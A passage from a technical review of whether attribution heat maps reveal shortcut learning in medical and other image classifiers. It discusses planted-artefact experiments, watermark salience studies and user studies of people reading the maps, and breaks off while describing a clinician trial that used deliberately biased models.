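CDEP did best, but only slightly better than leaving the plaster images out of training. The gradient penalty's poor result may partly reflect its memory needs, which forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. (A later publication, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), gives AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97 for CDEP on the two tests.)

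The AUROCs give little evidence about whether the ordinary network used the plasters. About half of the benign test images contain a plaster, so the AUROC on all images is roughly the average of the AUROC without plaster images and the AUROC for malignant images against plaster images. This average is 0.93 for both networks, from 0.87 and 0.99 for the ordinary network and from 0.88 and 0.98 for the network trained without plasters. Both networks almost always ranked the plaster images as less suspicious than the malignant ones, so the plaster images are probably easy to classify for other reasons as well.

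Neither test set contains a melanoma next to a plaster, the case where the shortcut would do the most harm. The evidence that the ordinary network relied on plasters, and that CDEP reduced this reliance, comes mainly from Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM is a different attribution method from the one in CDEP's penalty, which makes the check more independent, but adding plasters to images of melanomas and measuring the change in score would be more convincing.

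### Classifying skin images with the lesion hidden

Hiding the lesion can reveal clues nobody has thought to look for. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained Inception-v4 networks on several versions of 2,594 ISIC images. In one version they blackened the lesion but kept its outline, and in another they covered it with a black rectangle. In the most extreme version, the rectangle covered at least 250 × 250 pixels of each 299 × 299 image, or about 70% of the area. They altered the test images in the same way as the training images.

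Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training image, so that all images had the same background. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blackened, outline kept | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Under a rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
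| Under a rectangle covering about 70% | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The AUROC of 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved on 100 ISIC images with the lesion in full view. The comparison is not fair, because the test images were different and the networks had trained on masked images. But 0.711 is well above the chance level of 0.5, which completely black images gave, as expected.

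The largest rectangles still leave a little medically relevant information, although Bissoto and colleagues write that they leave none. They centred each rectangle on the lesion and kept any that were already larger than the minimum, so its position and sometimes its size still depended on the lesion, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign moles. In the column with the average background, little except the rectangle differs between images, yet the AUROC is still 0.670 for the fitted rectangles and 0.598 for the large ones. The background therefore added about 0.11 to the AUROC when the large rectangle hid the lesion, and about 0.05 when the lesion was visible.

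Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, object to the rectangular masks, pointing out that shape is crucial for characterising a lesion. But a rectangle hides the shape, so this objection makes the high AUROCs harder to explain. A better objection is that the surrounding skin can contain legitimate evidence, such as blood vessels. As with the chest films, success on masked images shows that the images still contain predictive information, but not that a network trained on full images uses it.

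To identify the clues, researchers in the 2020 study checked every image by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and plasters. Networks could detect each artefact easily (AUROCs from 0.853 to 0.982), but the artefacts each correlated only modestly with malignancy in this part of the collection.

Weak clues can add up, though. Suppose each of the seven artefacts appears on 60% of malignant images and 40% of benign ones, independently of the others. One artefact alone gives an AUROC of 0.60, but counting how many are present gives 0.77. Bissoto and colleagues think the networks more likely used subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

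The researchers couldn't settle the question with attribution maps, because they found Grad-CAM too coarse and couldn't get useful maps from guided backpropagation on their complex network. They also rejected occlusion, because blurring an area might hardly change the output, while a solid colour could confuse the network. Instead, they looked at which images had the most similar internal features. The network trained on full images grouped images with oval outlines together, whether the outlines came from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or large lesions. Networks trained with rectangles grouped images by the size and position of the lesion.

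The team also built "trap sets", in which artefacts that predict malignancy in training predict the opposite in testing. They tried to correct for the artefacts with Learning Not to Learn, a method in which extra classifiers detect the artefacts from the network's features while reversed gradients change those features to make detection harder. The table shows AUROCs for ResNet-18 on the trap test set and on dermoscopic images from a teaching atlas.

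| Training | Trap test set | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 |

Replacing the background helped most on the trap set but slightly lowered the AUROC on the atlas, perhaps because it also removed useful skin. Hair, bubbles and rulers can lie on top of the lesion, where replacing the background does not remove them.

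### Tumour cells and three kinds of bias

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, usually stained so that nuclei look blue and most other structures pink. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues trained three GoogLeNet networks to recognise melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer in 200 × 200 pixel image tiles. Their weighted F1 scores were 0.87, 0.95 and 0.90.

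The researchers used LRP with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the convolutional layers. With this combination, only the fully connected layer can split relevance into evidence for and against cancer. Sixt and colleagues proved that this alpha-beta setting can make maps nearly independent of the class. All maps shared one colour scale, as Bach and colleagues had suggested.

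The researchers compared the maps with a pathologist's labels for thousands of individual cells. They averaged the positive relevance around each cell and measured how well it separated cancer cells from other structures. The maps from all three networks did much better than random maps. The melanoma maps were less accurate because they also gave some relevance to lymphocytes, immune cells that had entered the tumour. Without the two test images that contained these cells, the AUROC was 0.94. Lymphocytes often accompany tumours, so they are a plausible shortcut, but the experiment measured localisation and didn't test how the score changes when they are absent.

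Hägele and colleagues also raised the share of cancer images in each training batch from 50% to 80%. The melanoma network then found more of the cancer, and its maps became almost entirely red. Its F1 score stayed about the same because more of its positive predictions were wrong.

Raising the share of cancer images in the training set from 50% to 80% multiplies the prior odds of cancer by 4, which adds about 1.4 to the log odds that an ideal network gives every image. Part of the increase in red on the map can therefore come from the mix of training images rather than from anything in the tissue.

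The researchers then studied three kinds of bias, each with a comparison network that didn't have it.

In a set of 2,116 breast tissue tiles, each label depended only on the cell in the middle. The network's relevance was concentrated there, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere in a tile. The ordinary test set couldn't reveal the problem because its labels followed the same rule. Training on random crops of 120 × 120 pixels moved the labelled cell away from the centre, spread the relevance more evenly and improved the AUROC by 5%. A bright centre in a single heat map could simply mean that the middle cell is cancerous, so the average over many tiles is more informative.

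To tie an artefact to the cancer class, the researchers replaced a 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer tile with a colour similar to the stain. The square covers less than 0.1% of the tile and is sometimes barely visible, but the network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same artefact. Its maps were bright on the square instead of the cells. Pixel-level maps are most useful for this kind of shortcut, because a coarse Grad-CAM cell would mix the square with the surrounding tissue.

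**A tissue type missing from training.** One melanoma network was trained without examples of necrosis, or dead tissue, which is common in tumours but isn't itself a sign of cancer in this task. On five test images, the average relevance was positive in half of the necrotic areas examined, so the network treated those areas as cancer. A network trained with necrosis gave these areas more consistent values. The first network's error is not a shortcut, because its training data contained no necrosis to correlate with the label. The heat map still shows developers which kind of tissue to add to the training data.

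Hägele and colleagues argue that maps can uncover such biases from a single image, without a new labelled test set. This helps when expert labels are expensive, but the researchers knew which biases to look for. A developer who doesn't know might see relevance in a corner of the image and dismiss it as noise.

### Shortcuts in brain scans

A magnetic resonance image (MRI) has no fixed brightness scale, and different scanners produce different contrast, noise and gradual changes in brightness across the head. Software that removes the skull or aligns the brain with a template can also leave traces in the image. If most patients come from one site and most healthy volunteers from another, any of these differences can predict the diagnosis.

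Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to Alzheimer's disease and sex because, they note, networks can recognise a person's sex and race from brain MRI, although clinicians generally can't say which features allow this. A heat map from a classifier that uses such features may highlight ordinary anatomy, giving a reader no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The map may also look blank because the evidence is spread thinly. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, and a lesion covering 100 of them adds 0.5 to the score, or 0.005 per pixel. The scanner's overall brightness adds 1.0 across the whole scan, or 0.0001 per pixel. Brightness contributes twice as much as the lesion, but on a colour scale set by the pixel with the highest attribution, it reaches only 2% of full colour. Adding up the attributions by region would show that 0.99 of the total 1.5 lies outside the lesion, but it would not show that brightness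 is the cause.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers tested networks on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol, including scans taken with a coil inside the rectum, the AUROC fell by 0.05 on average. The networks may have learned a shortcut, but unfamiliar contrast can also make a real tumour harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a scan the brightness and noise of another scanner while leaving the anatomy unchanged. If a healthy person's cancer score rises when the scan is altered to look like those from a hospital with many cancer patients, the network uses the scanner as evidence.

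### Compact, widespread and global features

A heat map is most useful when the shortcut is a compact object. It is harder to read when the shortcut is a texture, and harder still when it is a property of the whole image.

| Feature | Examples | Maps that can show it | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact object | Ink, plaster, corner square | Pixel-level maps; Grad-CAM if the object is about as large as a cell of its grid | Remove or insert the object |
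| Widespread texture | Hair, scanner noise, grain of the stain | Maps summed over regions, with positive and negative values kept apart | Change the texture but keep the shapes |
| Global property | Colour, brightness, head size | No single map reliably; comparisons between groups or with a matched reference image | Change the property throughout the image |

The evidence for a texture is the relation between neighbouring pixels. A very simple texture detector is the score |x1 − x2|, the absolute difference in brightness between two pixels. If their values are 5 and 6, the score is 1, and integrated gradients with a zero reference gives attributions of −5 and +6. If the values are 6 and 5, the attributions are +6 and −5. The map looks like noise, and averaging the attributions over the two images leaves only 0.5 per pixel. The sum of the absolute attributions is 11 in both cases, so it still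 shows that something in this area matters. Grad-CAM might highlight the area more clearly, but it couldn't identify the texture as the cause.

For a global property such as brightness, the matched reference is the same scan adjusted to another scanner's brightness. The integrated gradients then sum to the effect of the brightness change on the classifier's output, just as they sum to the effect of a marker when the reference is the same radiograph with the marker edited out. Each pixel's share may still be too faint to see.

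Global features are also harder to remove with penalties on attributions. Rieger and colleagues compared a local and a global feature on handwritten digits. When a grey square in a random corner predicted the digit, ordinary training gave 60.1% test accuracy, and three penalties raised it to between 97.2% and 99.0%. When the digit's colour predicted it and the colours were inverted in the test images, ordinary training gave 0.2%. One penalty, CDEP, raised this to 31.0%, while the other two did no better than random guessing. A penalty can target the pixels of a square, but the pixels that carry the colour also form the digit's shape.

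When an image feature has no clear location, developers can work on the network's internal features instead. Müller and Berens divided these internal features into one part for the disease and another for an unwanted attribute such as sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the parts. Their best models also used a more balanced sample of the training data. They tested the models on images in which the correlation between disease and attribute was reversed. This test works even when nobody can see where the attribute is.

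## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Cases such as the horse photographs with source tags are known because a map led someone to a shortcut. Nobody can count the shortcuts that maps failed to reveal. Ordinary test results don't reveal them either if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, as Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) note in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, a study of chest radiographs.

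Experimenters can test heat maps by planting a shortcut. They add a feature, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a network on the whole set. They train a second network on images in which the tag doesn't predict the class. They then know which network could have learned to use the tag as a shortcut, and can check whether the heat maps show a difference between the two.

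### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of shortcut-using networks whose maps don't reveal the shortcut. The false alarm rate is the share of clean networks whose maps seem to reveal one. Suppose experimenters train 100 networks of each kind, and the maps highlight the planted tag for 80 of the networks that use it and 40 of those that don't. The miss rate is then 20% and the false alarm rate is 40%.

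Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter to an auditor. If 100 of 1,000 hospital models used the tag, these maps would flag 80 of them, but would also flag 360 of the 900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 440 flagged models, or 18%, would have the shortcut. A case study that reports a bright tag and a confirmed shortcut describes one of those 80 and doesn't show how often the maps flag clean models.

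A network may not use a planted feature, so experimenters also have to check whether it does. They do this with an intervention test, which doesn't involve the heat maps.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training set onto a photograph of sky and every dog onto one of bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network also sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

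The researchers compared the maps of 190 images with an ideal map that put all attribution on the background rather than the animal. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, two versions of LRP scored 0.65 and 0.69, and the plain gradient scored 0.62. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps and one that takes their variance, scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

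A second comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without an animal. All methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with the variance version of SmoothGrad rising from 0.08 to 0.98. This comparison is easy to pass, because a method that outlined the bamboo stems regardless of what the network had learned would also produce similar maps with and without the dog.

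The study concludes that the methods can diagnose a spurious background. However, these scores come only from the network with the shortcut, so they can show whether the methods miss a shortcut but not whether they indicate one that isn't there. The study also found that maps reveal little about wrong labels in the training data. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps of those images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99 with the maps from a network trained on the right labels.

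### A hospital tag on hand and knee radiographs

A later study added the missing clean networks and used medical images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort 12,282 radiographs of children's hands into five stages of bone development, and 5,778 knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis. A third task was to recognise dog breeds. They planted one of three features in a single class:

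- a tag with the letters MGH
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background

To check whether a network relied on a feature, they took images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the affected class. They then added the feature and scored the network by the fraction of images that moved into that class. If adding the tag moved 180 of 200 hand radiographs into "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. They counted a network as using the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for all three features and all classes.

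The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hands, uses tag | Hands, clean | Knees, uses tag | Knees, clean | Dogs, uses tag | Dogs, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
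| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

These numbers measure similarity between images, not miss or false alarm rates. The clean network's maps resemble the ideal tag map almost as closely as those of the network that uses the tag, and more closely for the plain gradient. An auditor who saw only the network that uses the tag would therefore read too much into its high scores for dogs. The evidence about the shortcut is in the difference between the two networks' scores, which ranges from −0.05 to 0.21.

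Adebayo and colleagues warn that guided backpropagation is the most prone to false alarms, and its scores for clean networks are the highest. But it separates clean networks from those with planted shortcuts at least as well as the other methods on knees and dogs, and nearly as well as integrated gradients on hands. This is surprising because the method did badly in the randomisation tests.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the check counted only changes in the predicted class, and a clean network could respond to the tag without changing its prediction. For example, a tag might raise the pre-puberty score from 1 to 2 while another class stayed at 5. The network would count as clean, but a faithful map of the pre-puberty score should mark the tag.

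The blurred background was much harder to find than the tag or the stripes. With all four methods, the researchers had trouble showing that a network relied on the blur, even when they knew what to look for. A blur has no outline and is visible only as missing detail.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

An auditor who suspects the tag can choose radiographs that have it and compute maps for the class the tag predicts. Adebayo and colleagues recommend both steps and describe them as necessary. An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may do neither. If the tag is on 2% of the radiographs and the auditor looks at 50 random ones, the chance of seeing no tag is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Even if a tagged radiograph turns up, the auditor may look at the map for the wrong class.

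To simulate an auditor who never sees the tag, the researchers compared the two kinds of network using their maps of untagged images. They reasoned that similar maps would give the auditor no warning. On hand radiographs, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag.

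That conclusion may be right, but the scores don't establish it. Two clean networks trained from different random weights also produce different maps, so the study needed to measure their similarity as a baseline. Without that baseline, a score of 0.37 could reflect the shortcut or ordinary variation between training runs. An auditor also usually has only one network, so there is nothing to compare its maps with.

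The researchers found the same difficulty with concept activation, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. This method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for the two kinds of network did not differ significantly.

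*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), objects that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. On simple artificial images, a method that returned pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, while a perfect method scored 1. (Adebayo and colleagues had measured an SSIM near zero between random images, so the score probably depends a lot on how the maps are scaled.)

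Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a classifier that takes one explanation and predicts whether it came from a network with a shortcut. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on heat maps of small pictures of simple shapes, where guessing would be right half the time.

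| Planted feature | All images | Affected class, feature absent | Other classes, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

With equal numbers of both kinds of network, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so the two error rates average about 17% for the stripe. The classifier also did better than chance on images without the feature, so the maps contained traces of the shortcut even then. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see these traces.

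This weakens the claim that maps contain no information about unknown shortcuts, but it gives an auditor little practical help. The classifier had learned from the maps of 140 networks with known answers, all involving the same planted feature as the test, so the shortcut was unknown only to someone looking at a single map.

### A shortcut that is missing from the test image

A map of a test image can't highlight an object that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) show how this can mislead an auditor. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, left the photographs of cows unchanged and fine-tuned a ResNet-18. On test photographs without the square, the network often labelled sheep as cows. The Grad-CAM map for one of these mislabelled sheep highlighted the animal and gave no sign that the missing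 square had caused the error.

Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training images. For any image, backpropagation can compute how the network's error on that image would change with each weight. If g is this list of slopes, the influence of a training image on a test image is the cosine similarity

S = (g_train · g_test) / (|g_train| · |g_test|).

For a network with two weights, slopes of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give S = 24/25 = 0.96, so a training step that reduces the error on one image also reduces it on the other. Slopes of (3, 4) and (4, −3) give S = 0, so a small step that reduces the error on one image has no effect on the other. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map of which parts of that image mattered. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map was bright on the square.

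They also tested the maps on small photographs. They kept only part of a training image, filled in the rest with the mean colour, trained the network on it for one step and measured the error on the test image. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the error by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the difference was no longer significant.

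Another experiment varied the share of training dog photographs with a coloured patch in 17 steps from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network mislabelled more of the ships with the patch as dogs. It still recognised dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. The share of the heat maps' brightest pixels that fell inside the patch also rose. Part of this rise may have occurred simply because more training images had a patch for their maps to mark.

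The comparison with Grad-CAM shows that an auditor should also look at images from the training set. It does not test Grad-CAM's accuracy, because even a correct map of the sheep in the comparison could not have marked the square. A map of one of the training sheep might have revealed the square without any new method.

Other researchers search for shortcuts without heat maps. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) use prediction depth, a measure of how difficult an image is for a network, to find the layers in which a shortcut's features appear. They report that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with the depth at which it appears and with how much the network relies on it. Their method does not show where the shortcut is in the image.

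### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The planted tags and squares share a weakness as tests, because a map might mark them only for being bright and sharp-edged. In *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues argue that this is the main reason maps mark them. Their paper challenges the usual reading of the source tag on the horse photographs.

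They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and overlaid a light, translucent watermark with a logo and some text in the upper part of the picture. They made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it.
- In the last version, no image had it.

For each version, they trained networks with three convolutional layers, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. The table gives the average AUROCs.

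| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The first row confirms the shortcut, because the AUROC fell by 0.133 when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

The researchers then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They used deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, and LRP with two different rules (epsilon, and alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1). For each map, they divided the average absolute attribution of a pixel in the watermark by the average for the whole image. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a value of 2 means the watermark received about 24% of the total absolute attribution.

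For all three kinds of network, this ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. That is close to what would be expected if the maps mainly reflected salience, or conspicuous structure in the image. If they had reflected what the networks had learned about the classes, the ratio should have been much higher for networks trained on confounded images.

The next table shows the percentage of the variance in the ratio that each factor explained.

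| Method | Watermark present in test image | Confounded or balanced training | Balanced training or no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54 | 3 | 17 |

An edge filter that uses no network gave a similar result, with the watermark's presence explaining 39% of the variance. The researchers got much the same results when they repeated the experiment with the watermark in random positions.

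Even with an ideal method, the training version would not explain all the variance, because a map cannot mark a watermark that isn't there. Suppose that such a method gave a ratio of 3 when a confounded network saw the watermark and 1 in the other three cases. The training version, the watermark's presence and their interaction would then each explain about 33% of the variance. The observed 2% to 3% is far below that.

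In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. In one training set, they darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs, so that brightness helped predict the class. In another, they spread the changes evenly over the classes. With every method tested except deconvolution, brighter test images had more attribution on the lightness channel, whichever set the network was trained on. Deconvolution responded to the brightness changes only when the network was trained on the first set, as a shortcut detector should.

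### Suppressor variables

A watermark that is unrelated to the class can still improve a network's predictions if it acts as a suppressor variable, which is a feature that helps the model remove noise from another feature. The empty pixel used to cancel a film's exposure in Kindermans and colleagues' example was a suppressor.

Suppose a network recognises dogs by the brightness of one fur pixel, and a watermark adds 0.4 to both this pixel and a pixel on a black wall. The best score is then the fur pixel's brightness minus the wall pixel's, because the subtraction cancels the watermark.

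| Image | Fur pixel | Wall pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Watermark | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Watermark, wall pixel covered | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

For the image with the watermark, gradient times input gives (0.7, −0.4). The map correctly marks the wall pixel, because the network uses it and covering it changes the score. But there is no shortcut, since adding or removing the whole watermark does not change the score. An intervention test should therefore change the complete feature, because covering only part of a marker can make a suppressor look like a shortcut.

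Clark and colleagues say that attribution is useful for finding shortcuts only if the marked features have a statistical association with the label. They cite earlier work finding that removal tests of faithfulness give higher scores to maps that mark suppressors. Marking the wall pixel is an error by their standard, but not by the definition of faithfulness. A map that marks suppressors can be faithful to the network and still lead an auditor to look for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

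The watermark in the balanced training set could have been a suppressor, but Clark and colleagues reject this as the main explanation because the watermark received even more attribution in networks trained on images without watermarks.

### Salience or a response to the watermark

The experiment is strong evidence that a watermark can be bright on these maps even if it didn't predict the class in training. The evidence is weaker for the further claim that the maps are "largely independent of the actual model."

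Taking absolute values removes information that could have separated the networks. For example, the suppressor network scores an image as fur minus wall, and a shortcut network scores it as fur plus wall. On the image with the watermark, their maps are (0.7, −0.4) and (0.7, 0.4). The absolute maps are identical, but the signed attributions sum to 0.3 and 1.1. Without the watermark, both sums are 0.3, so the signed sums correctly show that only the shortcut network's score depends on the watermark. The ratio that Clark and colleagues used can't capture this difference.

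Another objection, which the paper doesn't raise, is that the high attribution to the watermark in networks trained without it is not clearly a false alarm. These networks had an AUROC of 0.898 on ordinary images, but 0.871 on the balanced set and 0.847 on the confounded set. The watermark was the only systematic difference between these test sets, so it must have changed the networks' outputs. The networks had never learned to ignore it, and a faithful map should mark it. The larger fall on the confounded set also suggests that the watermark tended to push outputs towards "cat", although this varied between training runs.

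The balanced networks provide the stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues, because their AUROC hardly changed between the test sets and their maps were still bright on the watermark. But a stable AUROC doesn't prove that each image's score stayed the same. A direct test would be to measure how much the score changes between the versions of each image with and without the watermark, and check whether the attribution on the watermark rises with that change. If it didn't, the maps would be unfaithful as well as uninformative about the class.

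The reference image also explains part of the pattern. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed practically the same. But under Gradient SHAP and the LRP epsilon rule, the watermark received less attribution than the same area without it. Integrated gradients changed in the same way for two of the three kinds of network and showed no visible shift for the third. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark more attribution.

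Clark and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that raw pixel values drive the attributions. A more specific explanation for integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP is that the all-zero reference had changed from black to white, so a light watermark would receive little attribution.

The conclusion is also limited because Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor DeepLIFT, and they used default settings and a single small architecture. Sixt and colleagues had already found that the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 depends little on a network's later layers, so the rule's poor result is unsurprising.

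The criticism doesn't undermine the source-tag case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also added the tag to a picture of a car, and the classifier then detected a horse. Salience in a heat map can't explain that result. Their deep network's heat maps also placed relevance on the horse and rider, even though the photographs contained the same conspicuous tag. The two classifiers had very different designs, so this comparison is only suggestive, but salience alone would not predict the difference between their heat maps.

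Clark and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the informative feature stands out no more than its surroundings. For radiographs, experimenters could put a laterality marker on every film, using one typeface for sick patients and another of equal size and brightness for healthy ones. An edge detector would mark both equally. Experimenters would also train control networks on films with randomly assigned typefaces. A useful method would have to give the marker more attribution in the networks that had learned to use the typeface than in the controls.

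## People reading the maps

A map can reveal a shortcut only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. The reader is usually a developer or a clinician, although Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to read their maps. A developer can look at thousands of maps, compare several networks and edit images to test a suspicion, while a clinician sees one map for one patient, can't edit the image, and has to make a diagnosis even if the map makes no sense.

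### Choosing between two networks

In one study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM on 43 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to decide which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so the guided backpropagation maps did not help.

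In another study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09% against 69.20% for AlexNet. The workers saw only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so they could not tell from the predictions which network was more accurate. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

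The workers therefore recognised the better network from its maps. However, guided backpropagation alone produced most of their preference, and its maps hardly depend on a network's last layer. Some of the preference may come from how the maps look, since AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and VGG-16's are only 3, which could make VGG-16's maps sharper regardless of what it had learned.

The study didn't test whether people can find a shortcut, because neither network had a known fault. The workers also had two networks to compare, while an auditor often has only one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two designs that are more like an audit. In one, people choose between two models with similar validation performance, only one of which contains a bug. In the other, people see a single faulty model, with or without explanations,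 and researchers record whether participants identify the wrong reasons behind its predictions and whether they would trust it.

### Judging a faulty network

Adebayo and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged one model at a time. In the 2020 study, they asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

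| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on mislabelled images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who judged the shortcut model said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They were more firmly against the model trained on mislabelled images and one with a randomised last layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. A shortcut gives no such clue while it works, because the predictions are right. Adebayo and colleagues add that people can recognise a dog's breed themselves, and that it is unclear whether they would also rely on the predictions in a task they know nothing about.

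In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions, as a control.

| Shown with the predictions | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
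| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and the concept activation scores rejected the shortcut model. The median rating was 3 with the SmoothGrad maps and 4 without them, but this difference was not statistically significant among the warned participants. A rating of 3 means that people were unsure. That doubt may be enough for a developer, whose next step is an intervention test, but it is much less useful to someone who has to accept or reject the model on the spot.

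### Clinicians and a biased model

In the randomised study *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with heat maps and 231 saw them without. They read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The first two cases came without predictions, to measure baseline accuracy, and the next six came with them.

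Three of those six cases showed a standard model's predictions and three showed a deliberately biased model's, and the clinicians didn't know which was which. According to the trial's registration, as copied by Syfrah, each clinician met one of three biases:

- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart failure score for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
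- a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the radiograph

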